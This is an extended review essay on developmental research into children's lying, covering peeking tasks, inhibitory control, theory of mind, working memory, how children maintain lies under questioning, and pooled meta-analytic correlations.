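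Children aged 2 years 7 months to 3 years 6 months gave the answer that fitted the game 67 per cent of the time when the question was about winning or losing, which was better than chance. They did so 53 per cent of the time when it was about the bird or the fish, no better than chance, and 35 per cent of the time when they had to say what they had. In the next age group, up to 4 years 6 months, the three figures were 83, 79 and 73 per cent. Only one of the 41 youngest children answered every question in a way that fitted the false claim.

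Some of the youngest children's trouble came from the yes-bias. When the experimenter asked "Do you have a cow?", though no picture showed one, they answered correctly only 48 per cent of the time. Ahern and colleagues adjusted for this bias and still found a marked improvement with age, steepest at 3 years 7 months to 3 years 9 months. At the same age, the peekers in Evans and Lee's study went from mostly confessing to nearly all lying. This agreement suggests that something changes at around three and a half and that the earlier denials are a different kind of answer, though two small samples may agree by accident.

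Response times support the same conclusion. Williams, Ahern and Lyon found that older children, but not younger ones, took longer to answer falsely when asked whether they had won or lost. This delay is what we would expect if the older children had to suppress the truth. The younger children may have said what they wanted to be true without considering what was true, which would take no extra time. If toddlers' denials work the same way, toddlers have no "yes" to hold back, so there is no reason to expect inhibitory control to predict those denials.

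The wish account doesn't explain everything, though. If a denial were only a wish, it shouldn't matter whether the child understood that the adult hadn't seen the peek. But Leduc and colleagues found that children who grasped that other people may not know what they themselves know were more likely to lie. Some two-year-olds probably do lie, and failing the bird game doesn't prove that a child can't, because denying an earlier peek doesn't require contradicting anything in sight. Ahern and colleagues also predict that fewer children would lie if peeking left visible evidence, such as a window that would not close.

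### Only the children who peek can lie

Even if every denial were a deliberate lie, the temptation resistance task would leave out the children who don't peek. Weak inhibitory control makes children more likely to peek, so researchers are studying the effect of inhibitory control on lying in a group that inhibitory control helped to select.

Suppose 100 children take the test, 50 with strong inhibitory control and 50 with weak. In the strong group, 25 children peek, and 15 of those who peek lie. In the weak group, 45 peek, and 18 of those lie.

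| | Strong inhibitory control | Weak inhibitory control |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 50 | 50 |
| Peeked | 25 | 45 |
| Lied | 15 | 18 |
| Liars as a share of peekers | 60% | 40% |
| Liars as a share of all the children | 30% | 36% |

Children with strong inhibitory control lie more often than other children if we count only those who peeked, but less often if we count everyone, because fewer of them peek and have something to lie about. Both calculations are correct, but psychologists want to know how many children in each group would lie if all of them had something to hide. The experiment can't show this without some assumption about the 30 children who didn't peek.

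Suppose 5 of the 25 obedient children in the strong group would have lied if they had peeked, and 2 of the 5 in the weak group. Then 20 children in each group would lie if they all peeked, and inhibitory control would make no difference. The rates of 60 and 40 per cent would hold for all the children only if, in each group, those who obeyed would have lied as often as those who peeked.

Children who peek despite strong inhibitory control probably care less about rules than those who peek with weak inhibitory control. A child who minds breaking the rule about peeking probably also minds lying. Nearly all children with weak inhibitory control peek, whether or not they mind breaking the rule. Among children with strong inhibitory control, those who mind can stop themselves, so the ones who peek are mostly those who don't care much about the rule. They may lie more for the same reason, which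 would make inhibitory control appear to help children lie even if it doesn't.

How much this matters depends on how many children obey. In the studies by Evans and Lee, Williams and colleagues, and Leduc and colleagues, only 13, 7 and 4 children obeyed, respectively. Adding so few could change the estimates somewhat but is unlikely to account for the link in all three studies. Selection was much heavier in the Polish study, where 163 of 252 children obeyed. If selection worked as in my invented example, it should have produced a link between inhibitory control and lying, but Białecka-Pikul and colleagues found none.

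The Polish task had a second filter. If a child had left the box off the toy, so that both the child and the experimenter could see it, the experimenter didn't ask any questions. This removed 28 of the 89 peekers, who may have been the least able to cover up what they had done.

The procedure may explain why so few of the Polish children peeked. They had to lift a box or bend down to look through a slot, rather than just turn around, and the experimenter was away for 30 seconds instead of a minute. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues also suggest that Polish toddlers may be more willing than North American ones to follow an adult's rules. A parent's presence did not seem to matter, since children whose parents waited in another room peeked about as often as the rest.

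Researchers can avoid the selection problem with a game that gives every child a reason to deceive. In *Young children's self-benefiting lies and their relation to executive functioning*, children aged two to four played against an opponent and could win a reward only by lying. Most never lied, even after losing repeatedly, though more began to as the game went on. Children who lied more often scored higher on a combined measure of inhibitory control and cognitive flexibility, and on a separate measure of theory of mind. Differences in who peeked can't explain this link. But the combined score doesn't show how much inhibitory control contributed, and working out that lying wins the prize may depend more on flexibility. Zhao and colleagues, who scored inhibitory control separately, found that it predicted how children's lying developed in their hide-and-seek game.

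Inhibitory control could still matter in such games but matter very little after a child has peeked, when "no" is an obvious reply to the adult's question.

*Social, cognitive, and social cognitive influences on children's lie-telling* (2023), a master's thesis, tested 121 somewhat older children, aged three to six, with their parents. It also found that inhibitory control was not related to whether the children lied about peeking, and neither was false-belief understanding. The older children in the sample lied no more than the younger ones. Lying did vary with what the parents reported about their own behaviour, including whether they encouraged or modelled lying and how they responded when their child lied.

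## What lets a child keep a lie consistent under questioning?

Children keep getting better at sustaining a lie after they stop becoming more likely to tell one. In *Social, cognitive, and social cognitive influences on children's lie-telling*, older children were no more likely than younger ones to deny peeking at a toy, but they were significantly better at not giving themselves away when the experimenter asked what the toy was. Whatever improves between three and six seems to help them more with follow-up questions than with the initial denial.

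Talwar and Lee had found much the same in 2008, in the study that led them to propose three levels of lying. They tested 150 children aged three to eight, measuring their theory of mind, executive function and moral understanding of lies as well as whether they peeked and lied. According to *Children who start lying around three or four*, a summary of the study on the parenting site Artful Parent, 82 per cent of the children peeked and 64 per cent of those denied it, or about 79 children. The share who lied hardly varied with age. It was also lower than the 80 per cent or more that is usual after the age of five, perhaps because the experimenters first asked the children to promise to tell the truth.

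Age mattered much more when the adult asked what the toy was. Four-year-olds tended to name it, and children generally did not lie convincingly until about seven or eight. Talwar, Gordon and Lee (2007), in *Lying in the Elementary School Years*, describe a similar change in earlier research, where most liars aged three to five revealed what the toy was but about half of those aged six and seven claimed not to know.

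Talwar and Lee found that children's first denial was related to first-order belief understanding and inhibitory control, while keeping the lie consistent under questioning was related to second-order belief understanding. The link with inhibitory control came from only one of their three tests of executive function. The other two, including a memory game, were unrelated to lying.

### Why second-order belief might help

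In the three-level model, second-order understanding lets a child keep a lie consistent, because a good answer to the toy question depends on what the adult thinks the child knows. A child who never considers this can deny peeking and then treat the toy question as a new guessing game.

Talwar and colleagues tested this explanation on 172 children aged six to eleven. The experimenter asked a trivia question, told the child not to look at the answer and left the room. Half the children looked, and most of those lied about it. When the experimenter asked follow-up questions, some of the liars revealed that they had seen the answer. Older children and those with higher second-order belief scores were more consistent.

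Children of this age can normally pass a first-order test, so first-order understanding is unlikely to have separated the consistent liars from the others. The result is still open to doubt because vocabulary, experience of being questioned and reasoning about beliefs all improve between six and eleven, so consistent lying would go with any of them to some extent. The comparison also involved at most 86 liars, and the half of the sample who obeyed had no chance to show how well they could lie.

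A child can also avoid a leak through simpler reasoning, such as "If I say 'dog', she'll know I looked." This takes only first-order understanding, because it concerns what the adult will believe about a plain fact. A child could do without even that by learning never to mention anything connected with a misdeed. Second-order understanding may matter more when the safe answer depends on what an innocent child would know. Suppose the hidden toy has just barked. A child who hadn't peeked would say "a dog", and a child who claims to have no idea looks suspicious, so the liar has to work out how much the adult expects an honest child to know.

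### Lies that must fit the evidence

Peeking at a toy usually leaves no trace, so the experimenter can catch the child only through what the child says. In *When All Signs Point to You*, Evans, Xu and Lee (2011) used a task in which peeking left evidence. They told 247 Chinese children aged three to five not to lift a cup to see what was inside, then left each child alone with it. Lifting the cup spilled its contents. The experimenter came back and asked whether the child had peeked and how the contents had ended up on the table.

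A child who denies making a mess may then be asked how it happened. The child needs to give another cause, such as somebody bumping the table, that fits both the denial and what the adult can see. Evans, Xu and Lee found that children could do this by about four or five, and that their explanations became more sophisticated with age. Children don't reliably avoid naming a toy they have secretly seen until several years later.

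The difference may come from how the two questions are put. A child with a spilled cup can see the evidence and doesn't have to remember it, and the adult's question points to the problem. The toy question gives no such hint. If the hard part is noticing that the toy question is connected to the denial, children should leak much less when an experimenter asks "How could you know that?" before they guess.

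Evans, Xu and Lee then gave the cup task to 252 four-year-olds. Children with better theory of mind and children with better inhibitory control were more likely to tell a lie that fitted the evidence. Because all the children were four, age differences can explain very little of these links, so the evidence is stronger than a correlation across several years of childhood. The result also suggests that children don't need second-order belief understanding to lie consistently, since few four-year-olds have it. General ability could still explain the links, because bright four-year-olds tend to do well on tests of all kinds, and inventing a plausible accident takes vocabulary and some knowledge of how accidents happen.

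The cup task also requires inhibitory control, though less obviously than the toy question does. The child has to hold back the true cause, "I lifted it", and give another. A question about how something happened brings the true explanation to mind, just as a question about a toy brings its name to mind. The cup task therefore involves all three steps that Walczyk and colleagues describe.

### Inhibition and planning at three and four

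*Executive Functions and Young Children's Lie-Telling and Lie Maintenance* (O'Connor, Dykstra and Evans, 2020) examined whether 93 children aged three and four lied and whether they could maintain the lie. Hamzagic's summary on a university laboratory's blog, *The emerging ability to maintain lies in pre-school aged children*, describes the procedure. It was a temptation resistance task in which the children had to guess what a forbidden toy was, in this case an elephant, without hearing its sound.

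Of the 50 children who lied, 18 (36 per cent) kept the lie up by not naming the elephant. Hamzagic reports a success rate of 19.4 per cent, but that is out of all 93 children, including those who had nothing to lie about.

The researchers used two tests of inhibition. In one, which requires response inhibition, a bear puppet and a dragon puppet gave instructions, and the child had to obey the bear and ignore the dragon. The other was the day-night task, which requires conflict inhibition. For planning, the children did a simplified Tower of London with rings instead of balls, and for working memory they repeated numbers backwards.

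Response inhibition went with lying, while conflict inhibition and planning went with keeping the lie up. Working memory did not predict which liars succeeded.

The link between conflict inhibition and maintenance makes sense, because the child has to hold back "elephant" and say something else, much as the day-night task requires. The link between response inhibition and lying is harder to explain. The results for younger children suggested that saying "no" instead of "yes" might call on conflict inhibition, but O'Connor and colleagues' result counts against this. By three or four, replacing "yes" with "no" may be so easy that conflict inhibition no longer separates liars from confessors, but then it isn't clear why a less demanding form of inhibition would separate them.

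Some of these links may be due to chance, because the sample was small. A comparison of 18 successful liars with 32 unsuccessful ones has a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists call large. The number test didn't predict which children maintained their lies, but this doesn't rule out a moderate role for working memory. Small samples also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because only the larger estimates reach significance.

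Not naming the toy is also a lenient test of whether a child can maintain a lie. A child may not have seen the elephant well, or may be too shy to guess. In Evans and Lee's study, 24 per cent of the liars aged two and three did not name the toy, though hardly any children that age reason carefully about what an adult expects them to know. If a similar share of O'Connor's 50 liars avoided the answer by accident, that would explain 12 of the 18 successes. The researchers would then have been comparing a group of about six skilled liars and 12 lucky ones with everyone else.

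### Why planning might matter

In the Tower of London task, each move limits the moves that remain. A denial limits a child's later answers in a similar way. Children who say they didn't look at a toy can't then name it without explaining how they know what it is. A child who thinks ahead can see this before answering the first question, and might decide to say "I don't know" to whatever comes next or choose a first answer that is easier to defend, such as "I turned round, but I couldn't see it".

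A child uses working memory to recall the denial when asked about the toy, and planning to think about that question beforehand. Förster found that a ready-made alibi makes lying easier for adults. A child who has already settled on "I don't know" has a very simple alibi of the same kind, and needs less inhibition and less memory when the question comes.

So there may be two ways to reach the same safe answer. A child who hasn't planned has to hold back the word "elephant" and immediately think of another, while a child who has planned already has another word ready. If so, conflict inhibition should matter most for children who plan badly, and planning should matter more when children have longer to think between the peek and the questions. O'Connor and colleagues had too few successful liars to test the first prediction. An experimenter could test the second by varying the delay.

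Planning also helps a child choose whom to deceive. Prodan, Moldovan and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors*, give the example of a child who could tell a new classmate that he had been ill but wouldn't tell his teacher, because the teacher would ask his mother. The child has to think beyond the next question and consider who else could contradict the story.

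This account calls for some caution. Hamzagic points out that O'Connor and colleagues scored the Tower of London by the time and moves children needed, neither of which measures planning directly. A child who grabs the nearest ring will also do badly, so a low score may reflect weak inhibition. Planning also develops fastest several years later, and a three-year-old who has just peeked has only moments to plan before the adult returns. Williams and colleagues found that even two-year-olds who lied did better on a planning task than those who did not, although denying a peek needs almost no planning. Planning scores at these ages may mostly show which children are more advanced in general.

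Prodan and colleagues gave 196 children aged nine to eleven a trivia game in which they could cheat. They also interviewed the children about how minds work, examining whether they understood that knowledge can be more or less certain and that one event can mean different things to different people. A planning score from this interview predicted how well children maintained their lies. But the interview measures theory of mind, so the score presumably reflects what children understand about planning, not how well they plan. The result is consistent with the idea that planning helps children maintain lies, but it doesn't test that idea directly.

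### Results that disagree

No single ability goes with maintenance in every study, partly because the researchers measured different things.

| Study | Ages | What went with the first lie | What went with keeping it consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talwar and Lee | 3 to 8 | First-order belief, inhibitory control | Second-order belief |
| Talwar and colleagues | 6 to 11 | – | Second-order belief |
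| Evans, Xu and Lee | 4 | – | Theory of mind, inhibitory control |
| O'Connor and colleagues | 3 to 4 | Response inhibition | Conflict inhibition, planning |
| *Social, cognitive, and social cognitive influences on children's lie-telling* | 3 to 6 | Neither inhibitory control nor false belief | False belief, but not after controlling for age |
| Prodan and colleagues | 9 to 11 | Understanding of how minds interpret things | The same |

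The master's thesis fits least well because in that study neither inhibitory control nor false-belief understanding was associated with lying. Children who controlled semantic leakage better had better false-belief understanding, but the link was no longer significant after adjusting for age.

That last result is weaker evidence against theory of mind than it may seem. Psychologists usually measure false-belief understanding with a few pass-or-fail questions, which a child may pass by luck or fail through inattention. Age may be a better guide to a child's understanding than this score, because understanding grows with age and age is measured without error. An analysis that includes both can therefore attribute to age an effect that understanding produces. It would also give the same result if theory of mind had no effect and age mattered for some other reason, such as language. The thesis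 can't distinguish these two explanations, but the cup experiment partly can, because its 252 children were all the same age and the link with theory of mind still held.

The effect of theory of mind on peeking also varies. Prodan and colleagues cite research by O'Connor and Evans in which preschool children with better theory of mind were less likely to cheat, perhaps because they saw that someone might catch them. In Prodan and colleagues' own sample of older children, those with better theory of mind were more likely to cheat. Only children who peek can then lie to hide it, so either effect changes which children researchers can observe trying to sustain a lie.

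Studies of how well children maintain a lie are also selective, since only a child who has denied peeking can keep up the denial. According to Prodan and colleagues, school-age children weigh costs and benefits and may choose not to lie if discovery seems likely. Suppose 40 six-year-olds and 40 ten-year-olds have peeked, and only 20 in each group could keep up a lie. All the six-year-olds lie, but ten of the ten-year-olds who would fail realise it and confess. Then 50 per cent of the younger liars succeed (20 of 40) and 67 per cent of the older ones (20 of 30), although the two groups are equally good at answering questions and differ only in how well they judge when to lie.

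Real children between three and eight probably don't differ this much, because the share who lied hardly changed with age in Talwar and Lee's study. After age eight, the filter may matter more. The filter also gives planning another possible role, since a child who foresees awkward questions may decide that confessing is safer, and that child's planning would not appear in the maintenance results.

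All these findings are also limited by how briefly the children were questioned. Experimenters typically ask three or four follow-up questions at most, and O'Connor and colleagues judged whether children maintained a lie by one answer. A parent who suspects something can ask for details all afternoon and check them with a sibling. Children who keep a lie consistent through one question about a toy might fail on the third or fourth, especially if they have to remember each answer they invent. The kind of question matters too, as Ahern and colleagues found in the game with the bird and the fish.

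### What a listener notices

A leak harms a liar only if the listener notices it. When Yeter and colleagues told 128 children the story of the apple in the bed, 111 (87 per cent) chose Tom as the culprit, but only 94 (73 per cent) could also explain that he knew too much. Some of the others who chose Tom gave different reasons, such as his shirt being the same colour as the apple.

The lower figure is probably the better estimate of how many children noticed the slip. If the children who missed the clue were guessing between the two boys, then about as many would have chosen Tom by luck as the 17 who chose Peter. Subtracting 17 from the 111 who chose Tom leaves 94, the same as the number who could explain their choice.

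Children learn to notice leaks over many of the same years in which they learn to avoid them. Only one of the four five-year-olds could explain Tom's mistake, compared with 70 per cent of six-year-olds, 90 per cent of nine-year-olds and every child from twelve onwards. In earlier research by the same group, adults scored 90 per cent when a leak exposed the liar. A child who leaks is therefore much less likely to be caught by a five-year-old than by a psychologist.

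Yeter and colleagues also asked the children to justify their answers about Kevin, Marieke and the chocolate. Among the children who could justify a first-order answer, 79 per cent noticed the leak, compared with 43 per cent of those who could not. After controlling for age, the odds of noticing were still three times as high for the first group. This result is only just significant, because the plausible range for the odds ratio was 1.03 to 8.85 and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The range is so wide because only 21 children could not justify a first-order answer.

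Second-order understanding added nothing once the analysis included first-order understanding. To catch Tom, a child has to ask how he could know something his mother hadn't told him, which concerns only one person's knowledge. Yeter and colleagues suggest that mature first-order understanding may be enough. They also suggest that the test may miss some children who do have second-order understanding, because justifying a second-order answer takes so much verbal skill and executive function.

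If first-order understanding is enough to notice somebody else's leak, it may also be enough to see why one's own answer would be a leak. Second-order understanding would then matter less for maintaining a lie than the three-level model supposes, and part of a young liar's difficulty would be using first-order understanding under questioning. Listeners in this experiment could see every picture, had no truth to hold back and could take time to think, while a child facing the toy question has none of these advantages. This difference could explain how executive function contributes to lie maintenance, but Yeter and colleagues did not measure executive function, so their study can't test that explanation.

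Their sample also came from visitors to science festivals. The children were nine years old on average, and very few were at the ages when most liars leak. The comparison between noticing leaks and avoiding them relies on different children in different experiments. The researchers propose testing the same children as liars and as listeners, which would show whether those who miss Tom's mistake also name the toy.

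## Does working memory make children better liars?

According to the activation-decision-construction model, working memory should matter most for maintaining a lie, but O'Connor and colleagues found no sign of this in three- and four-year-olds. Most of the supporting evidence comes from two studies of older children.

### The Spaceboy card

Alloway, McCallum and colleagues (2015), in *Liar, Liar, Working Memory on Fire*, recruited 137 children aged six and seven from four British schools. They dropped two who didn't follow the rules of the game, which left 114 who were told not to peek and a comparison group of 21 who were allowed to.

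Each child answered three multiple-choice trivia questions, earning a token for each correct answer, and three tokens won a prize. After each of the first two questions, the experimenter turned over the card to show the answer, written in coloured ink above an unrelated picture. The answer to "What noise does a dog make?" was in red above a car, and the answer to a question about the colour of bananas was in blue above a boat. The third question asked for the name of the boy in "Spaceboy", a cartoon that doesn't exist, so no child could know the answer. The experimenter then left the child alone with the card for a minute while a hidden camera filmed. The back of the card had "Jim" written in green ink above a cartoon monkey.

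When she came back, she asked whether the child had peeked and then asked for the boy's name. Any child who said "Jim" got two trap questions, one about the colour of the ink and one about the picture. Alloway and colleagues classed children who lied on both questions as good liars, and those who lied on one or neither as bad liars.

The trap questions are needed because a child had a one in four chance of guessing "Jim", so a liar could say it, collect the prize and claim to have been lucky. Hardly anyone would guess a monkey, especially after seeing a car and a boat. The ink is a weaker clue, since an innocent child might well guess green after seeing red and blue. A liar who said "green" and then "a plane" would still have counted as a bad liar, though few adults would have suspected anything.

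Only 28 of the 114 children peeked, and 27 of those denied it. Alloway and colleagues left out the one who confessed and another who gave the wrong name. That left 26 liars, of whom 12 were good at lying and 14 were bad at it.

The children also took two computerised tests of working memory, which required them to process some information while storing other information. In the verbal test, the child saw a red letter for a second, then a black one, and had to say whether they matched. After several pairs, the child had to recall the red letters in order. The visuospatial test worked the same way, but with coloured shapes and their positions on a grid.

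| Average score | Good liars (12) | Bad liars (14) |
|---|---|---|
| Letters recalled (average for the age group is 100) | 93.5 | 84.3 |
| Letter pairs judged correctly | 11.5 | 7.3 |
| Positions recalled (average for the age group is 100) | 92.5 | 91.4 |
| Shape pairs judged correctly | 12.7 | 11.4 |

Good liars did better on both parts of the verbal test, but the two groups were nearly equal on the visuospatial test. Alloway and colleagues conclude that verbal, but not visuospatial, working memory helps children keep the parts of a lie in order. Working memory made no difference to which children peeked, so the peekers were not selected for good or bad memory, though they may have been selected for inhibitory control.

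### How much 26 liars can show

The gap in verbal working memory between good and bad liars was large, about one standard deviation, but the study had so few liars that the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.8 standard deviations. The finding is supported by a test of whether good and bad liars differed more among children forbidden to look than among those allowed to, and the result was at the usual threshold for significance (p = .05).

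The evidence for a difference between verbal and visuospatial memory is weaker still. The plausible range for the visuospatial gap is about -0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations, which overlaps the range for the verbal gap. The verbal gap was statistically significant and the visuospatial one wasn't, but that doesn't establish that the two kinds of memory matter differently.

The comparison group was meant to show that children who were allowed to look would admit it, but 8 of the 17 who looked denied it. No children lied in a similar group that Talwar and colleagues used in 2007. Alloway and colleagues suggest that British children may think "peeking" is naughty even with permission. If so, some children in the main group may also have denied looking because of the word "peeking".

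The researchers classified the trap answers of 14 children in the comparison group, and four of these children answered both trap questions wrong. Some may have been lying, but others may not have noticed the ink or remembered the monkey. Forgetful children in the main group would have passed for good liars too. This probably worked against the finding, because children with poor memories would have lowered the good liars' average.

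A press release on Newswise quotes Elena Hoicka, one of the researchers, as saying that verbal working memory has "strong links to lying". It also quotes Alloway telling parents that a child with a more believable excuse is more intelligent. The study supports neither remark well. Verbal working memory was unrelated to whether children lied, though the researchers could hardly have found a link when only one child in the main group confessed. They also didn't measure intelligence.

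### Test answers and older children

In *Verbal Deception From Late Childhood to Middle Adolescence*, Evans and Lee (2011) left participants aged 8 to 16 alone with the answers to a test and asked them not to look, but most did. A researcher then asked questions to find out first whether participants would lie about cheating and then how sophisticated their lies were. Evans and Lee measured sophistication by how well participants who denied looking avoided semantic leakage, which means saying things that contradict the lie.

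Evans and Lee also measured working memory, inhibitory control and planning. Executive function was correlated with how sophisticated the lies were, but not with whether participants lied. Alloway and colleagues report that participants who could repeat longer strings of numbers backwards were better at concealing their lies, and Williams reports the same for those who did better on the Tower of London, a planning test.

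Williams suggests that the decision to lie was unrelated to planning because, by the age of eight, most children who peek lie about it, which leaves few confessors to compare with the liars. The same explanation would apply to working memory. Motives may also matter more at this age, since an adolescent who confesses to cheating has probably weighed the consequences rather than failed to think of a denial. Alloway and colleagues point out that older children lie less often even though their working memory keeps improving, so better working memory evidently doesn't make people lie more.

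### A disappointing present

Williams found the opposite pattern with a different kind of lie. She and her colleagues asked 79 children aged 6 to 12 to rank five prizes, which ranged from a colourful slinky to a knitted sock. Later a second adult gave each child a prize the child had ranked low and said she had picked it out herself. She left while the child opened the box, then came back and asked how the child liked it. Forty-seven children said they liked it, then told the first adult that they didn't.

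The adult who gave the present also asked what the child liked about it and planned to do with it. Saying that the socks were soft and would be good on a cold day counted as keeping up the lie, but saying "I don't know" or offering to give them to a brother did not. By this standard, 25 of the 47 liars kept up the lie.

Children with higher digit span scores were more likely to tell the lie, but they were no better at keeping it up. Second-order belief understanding predicted which liars kept up the lie, but not which children lied. Williams and colleagues accounted for age in both analyses. Scores on the digit span and Stroop tasks were weakly related (r = 0.28), so inhibitory control is unlikely to explain the link between digit span and lying.

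Lying about a disappointing present makes different demands on a child than lying about the Spaceboy card. A child who has peeked at the card must avoid revealing a fact, while a child praising a sock only has to hide a feeling. Because the child is holding the sock, they can comment on its colour or softness without relying on memory. They do need some idea of what the giver would accept as genuine pleasure. The first answer may be harder, because the child has to weigh disappointment against the giver's feelings on the spot. Working memory may therefore help at the point in a lie when the child has most to keep in mind, which differs from lie to lie.

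### Why the results disagree

| Study | Ages | Memory test | Link with telling the lie | Link with keeping it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Connor and colleagues | 3 to 4 | Numbers backwards | – | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | From just under 4 | Numbers forwards and backwards | No | – |
| Talwar and Lee | 3 to 8 | Finding stickers in boxes | No | – |
| Alloway and colleagues | 6 to 7 | Letters, with a matching task | No | Yes |
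| Williams | 6 to 12 | Numbers forwards and backwards | Yes | No |
| Evans and Lee | 8 to 16 | Numbers backwards | No | Yes |

Some of the disagreement disappears when the columns are read separately. Talwar and Lee's negative result is about whether a child lied, as are the results of Zhao and colleagues and of Leduc and colleagues, who tested two- and three-year-olds. These results don't contradict the finding that working memory helps a child who has already lied. On that question, O'Connor and colleagues conflict directly with Alloway, Evans and Lee, and Williams's study with presents is a special case.

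Alloway and colleagues attribute Talwar and Lee's result to the kind of memory tested. Children searched six boxes for stickers, one at a time, and the experimenter scrambled the boxes after each turn. The children had to remember which boxes were already empty, which is mostly a visuospatial task. Williams counts the same study as evidence that working memory plays a part in lying because the liars did better on the Stroop task, though the box task came closer to testing memory alone.

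Age may explain the conflicting findings on lie maintenance. The type of test can't, since O'Connor and colleagues used backward digits, as Evans and Lee did. Three-year-olds may not understand the instruction to say numbers backwards, and if most of them get almost nothing right, the scores can't separate children with good memories from the rest. Remembering the denial also won't help a preschooler who doesn't see that the question about the toy is connected to it. By six or seven, more children see the connection, and how well they act on it may then depend on memory.

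Alternatively, the two results may not conflict. Suppose good liars do have better verbal working memory, by half a standard deviation. Researchers comparing 12 good liars with 14 bad ones would get a significant result less than a quarter of the time, and with O'Connor and colleagues' 18 and 32 liars, about two times in five. One significant result out of two would be unsurprising if the link is real and moderate, but also if there is no link and Alloway and colleagues got their result by chance.

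Even if working memory does help children lie, it may do so by supporting their theory of mind. Alloway and colleagues cite Keenan's proposal that a growing working memory lets children reason about false beliefs, and Wardlow's finding that college students with better working memory took more account of what their conversational partner didn't know. Children with good memories might then avoid naming the monkey because they are better at working out what the experimenter expects. Alloway and colleagues didn't test theory of mind, so their study can't show whether this is the reason. Williams tested both working memory and theory of mind, and only second-order belief understanding predicted which children kept up their lies.

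### The short life of an experimental lie

In all the experiments on lie maintenance, the test comes moments after the denial. To keep up a lie about the Spaceboy card, a child needs to remember "I said no", "green" and "monkey" while answering two trap questions. That is a light load for a school-age child, and perhaps too light to reveal much about memory, since many children with mediocre scores could manage it.

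None of these researchers questioned their participants again the next day. A child who claims on Monday not to have broken a window may have to repeat the claim on Thursday to somebody who has since talked to the neighbours. Working memory holds information for seconds, so the child has to store the story in long-term memory and retrieve it when asked, including any details invented under pressure. A child with an excellent digit span could still forget by Thursday which cousin they had said was in the garden. Repetition might make the lie easier, as preparing an alibi did for Förster's adults, but each retelling also gives the child another chance to contradict an earlier version. A one-minute experiment can't show which effect would be stronger.

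The number of listeners matters in a similar way. The children in Williams's study spoke to two adults, but the second was there to learn the truth, and every child told her that they would rather swap the present. None had to tell both adults the same false story or remember which of them had heard what, as a child must when lying to both a parent and a teacher.

Williams, McWilliams and Lyon (2020), in *Children's concealment of a minor transgression*, came closer to a real interview. They studied 752 children aged four to nine, some of whom had been maltreated, after toys appeared to break while each child played with a stranger. Because the breakage was staged, the researchers didn't have to rely on children breaking a rule, so they avoided the selection that leaves other experiments with a few dozen liars. Interviewers built rapport and then asked the children to recall what had happened,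 first freely and then with cues. However, the study measured whether children disclosed the breakage, and a child can conceal it by leaving it out, which is much easier to keep consistent than an invented story.

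## How strong are the links when all the studies are pooled?

Most experiments on lying and executive function compared a few dozen liars with a few dozen other children, and their results often differ. A meta-analysis takes a weighted average of many studies' results, so it can detect a link that is too weak for any one study to detect reliably. Two teams published meta-analyses of children's lying in 2021.

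Sai, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *Theory of mind, executive function, and lying in children*, pooled 47 papers with 5,099 participants aged 2 to 19. (Sai, Cheng and colleagues' review of brain activity recordings is a separate paper.) The average correlation with lying was 0.13 for executive function and 0.17 for theory of mind. Both correlations were statistically significant and in the expected direction.

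Lee and Imuta (2021), in *Lying and Theory of Mind*, covered only theory of mind but pooled more research, with 81 studies of 7,826 children aged 2 to 14 from 14 cultures. They found a correlation of 0.23 between theory of mind and lying.

Part of the gap between 0.17 and 0.23 may come from which studies each team included. Lee and Imuta included studies of how well children understand lies as well as studies of children telling them. A child who has to say whether someone in a story lied must think about what that person believes, so the test is close to being a theory-of-mind test itself. The two teams must also have drawn on many of the same experiments, so their averages don't confirm each other as two independent studies would.

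### What a correlation of 0.13 means

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.13 therefore means that executive function accounts for about 1.7 per cent of the variation in children's lying. The rest comes from other sources, including motives, parents, the situation, luck and errors in the tests.

Percentages of variation can make a link sound more negligible than it is, so psychologists often translate them into numbers of people. Suppose half of all children lie, and researchers compare 100 children whose executive function is above the median with 100 who are below it. A common shortcut adds half the correlation of 0.13 to the rate in the first group and subtracts it from the rate in the second, which gives about 56 liars against 44. This slightly overstates the difference, because it treats 0.13 as the correlation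 between two either-or scores. If both measures vary smoothly along a bell curve and the researchers cut each at the median, the split is about 54 to 46.

If researchers pick two children at random, the one with better executive function will also score higher on lying about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no link.

| Pooled link with lying | r | Share of variation | Pairs in which the child with the higher ability also scores higher on lying |
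|---|---|---|---|
| Executive function (Sai and colleagues) | 0.13 | 1.7% | 54 in 100 |
| Theory of mind (Sai and colleagues) | 0.17 | 2.9% | 55 in 100 |
| Theory of mind (Lee and Imuta) | 0.23 | 5.3% | 57 in 100 |

None of these links would help a parent guess which of two children is lying. They could still matter to a theory of how lying develops, because a theory can correctly identify one influence among many.

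### Why the single studies disagree

A link this weak would produce conflicting results even if it were equally strong in every study. The papers that Sai and colleagues pooled had about 108 participants on average. If the true correlation is 0.13, a study of that size has roughly a one in four chance of finding a significant result. Raising that chance to four in five would take about 460 children. Studies of lie maintenance are even less likely to detect a link, since they can compare only the children who lied. So differences in the children's ages or the choice of memory test may not be needed to explain why some experiments found a link with working memory and others did not.

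The pooled figure may be too high. With 108 children, a correlation must be at least about 0.19 to be significant, which is about 1.5 times the average. If researchers tend to publish significant results and leave the rest unpublished, the pooled studies will exaggerate the link. Sai and colleagues had 94 correlations between lying and executive function. If another 30 that averaged zero had gone unpublished, the true average would be about 0.10, counting each correlation equally. Halving the average would take 94 such missing results, which seems a lot for a small field. The 94 correlations are also not all independent, because they come from at most 47 papers and many must describe the same children taking different tests.

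### First lies and maintained lies

The overall average correlation of 0.13 combines different kinds of lying. Sai and colleagues found that executive function had a significantly weaker link with children's first lies than with their ability to maintain them. The correlation is therefore presumably below 0.13 for first lies and above it for maintaining them.

Lee and Imuta found a similar order for theory of mind. They used four categories: lies that somebody instigated, lies that children told spontaneously, understanding lies, and maintaining lies. Theory of mind had a positive link with all four, strongest for maintenance and weakest for spontaneous lies.

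The activation-decision-construction model predicts this order, since a false "no" needs almost no construction and a good answer to the toy question needs a lot. Motives may also contribute, because whether a child spontaneously denies peeking depends partly on fear and scruples, which matter less when the rules of a game invite the child to deceive. Studies of spontaneous lying also tend to leave out the children who never peeked.

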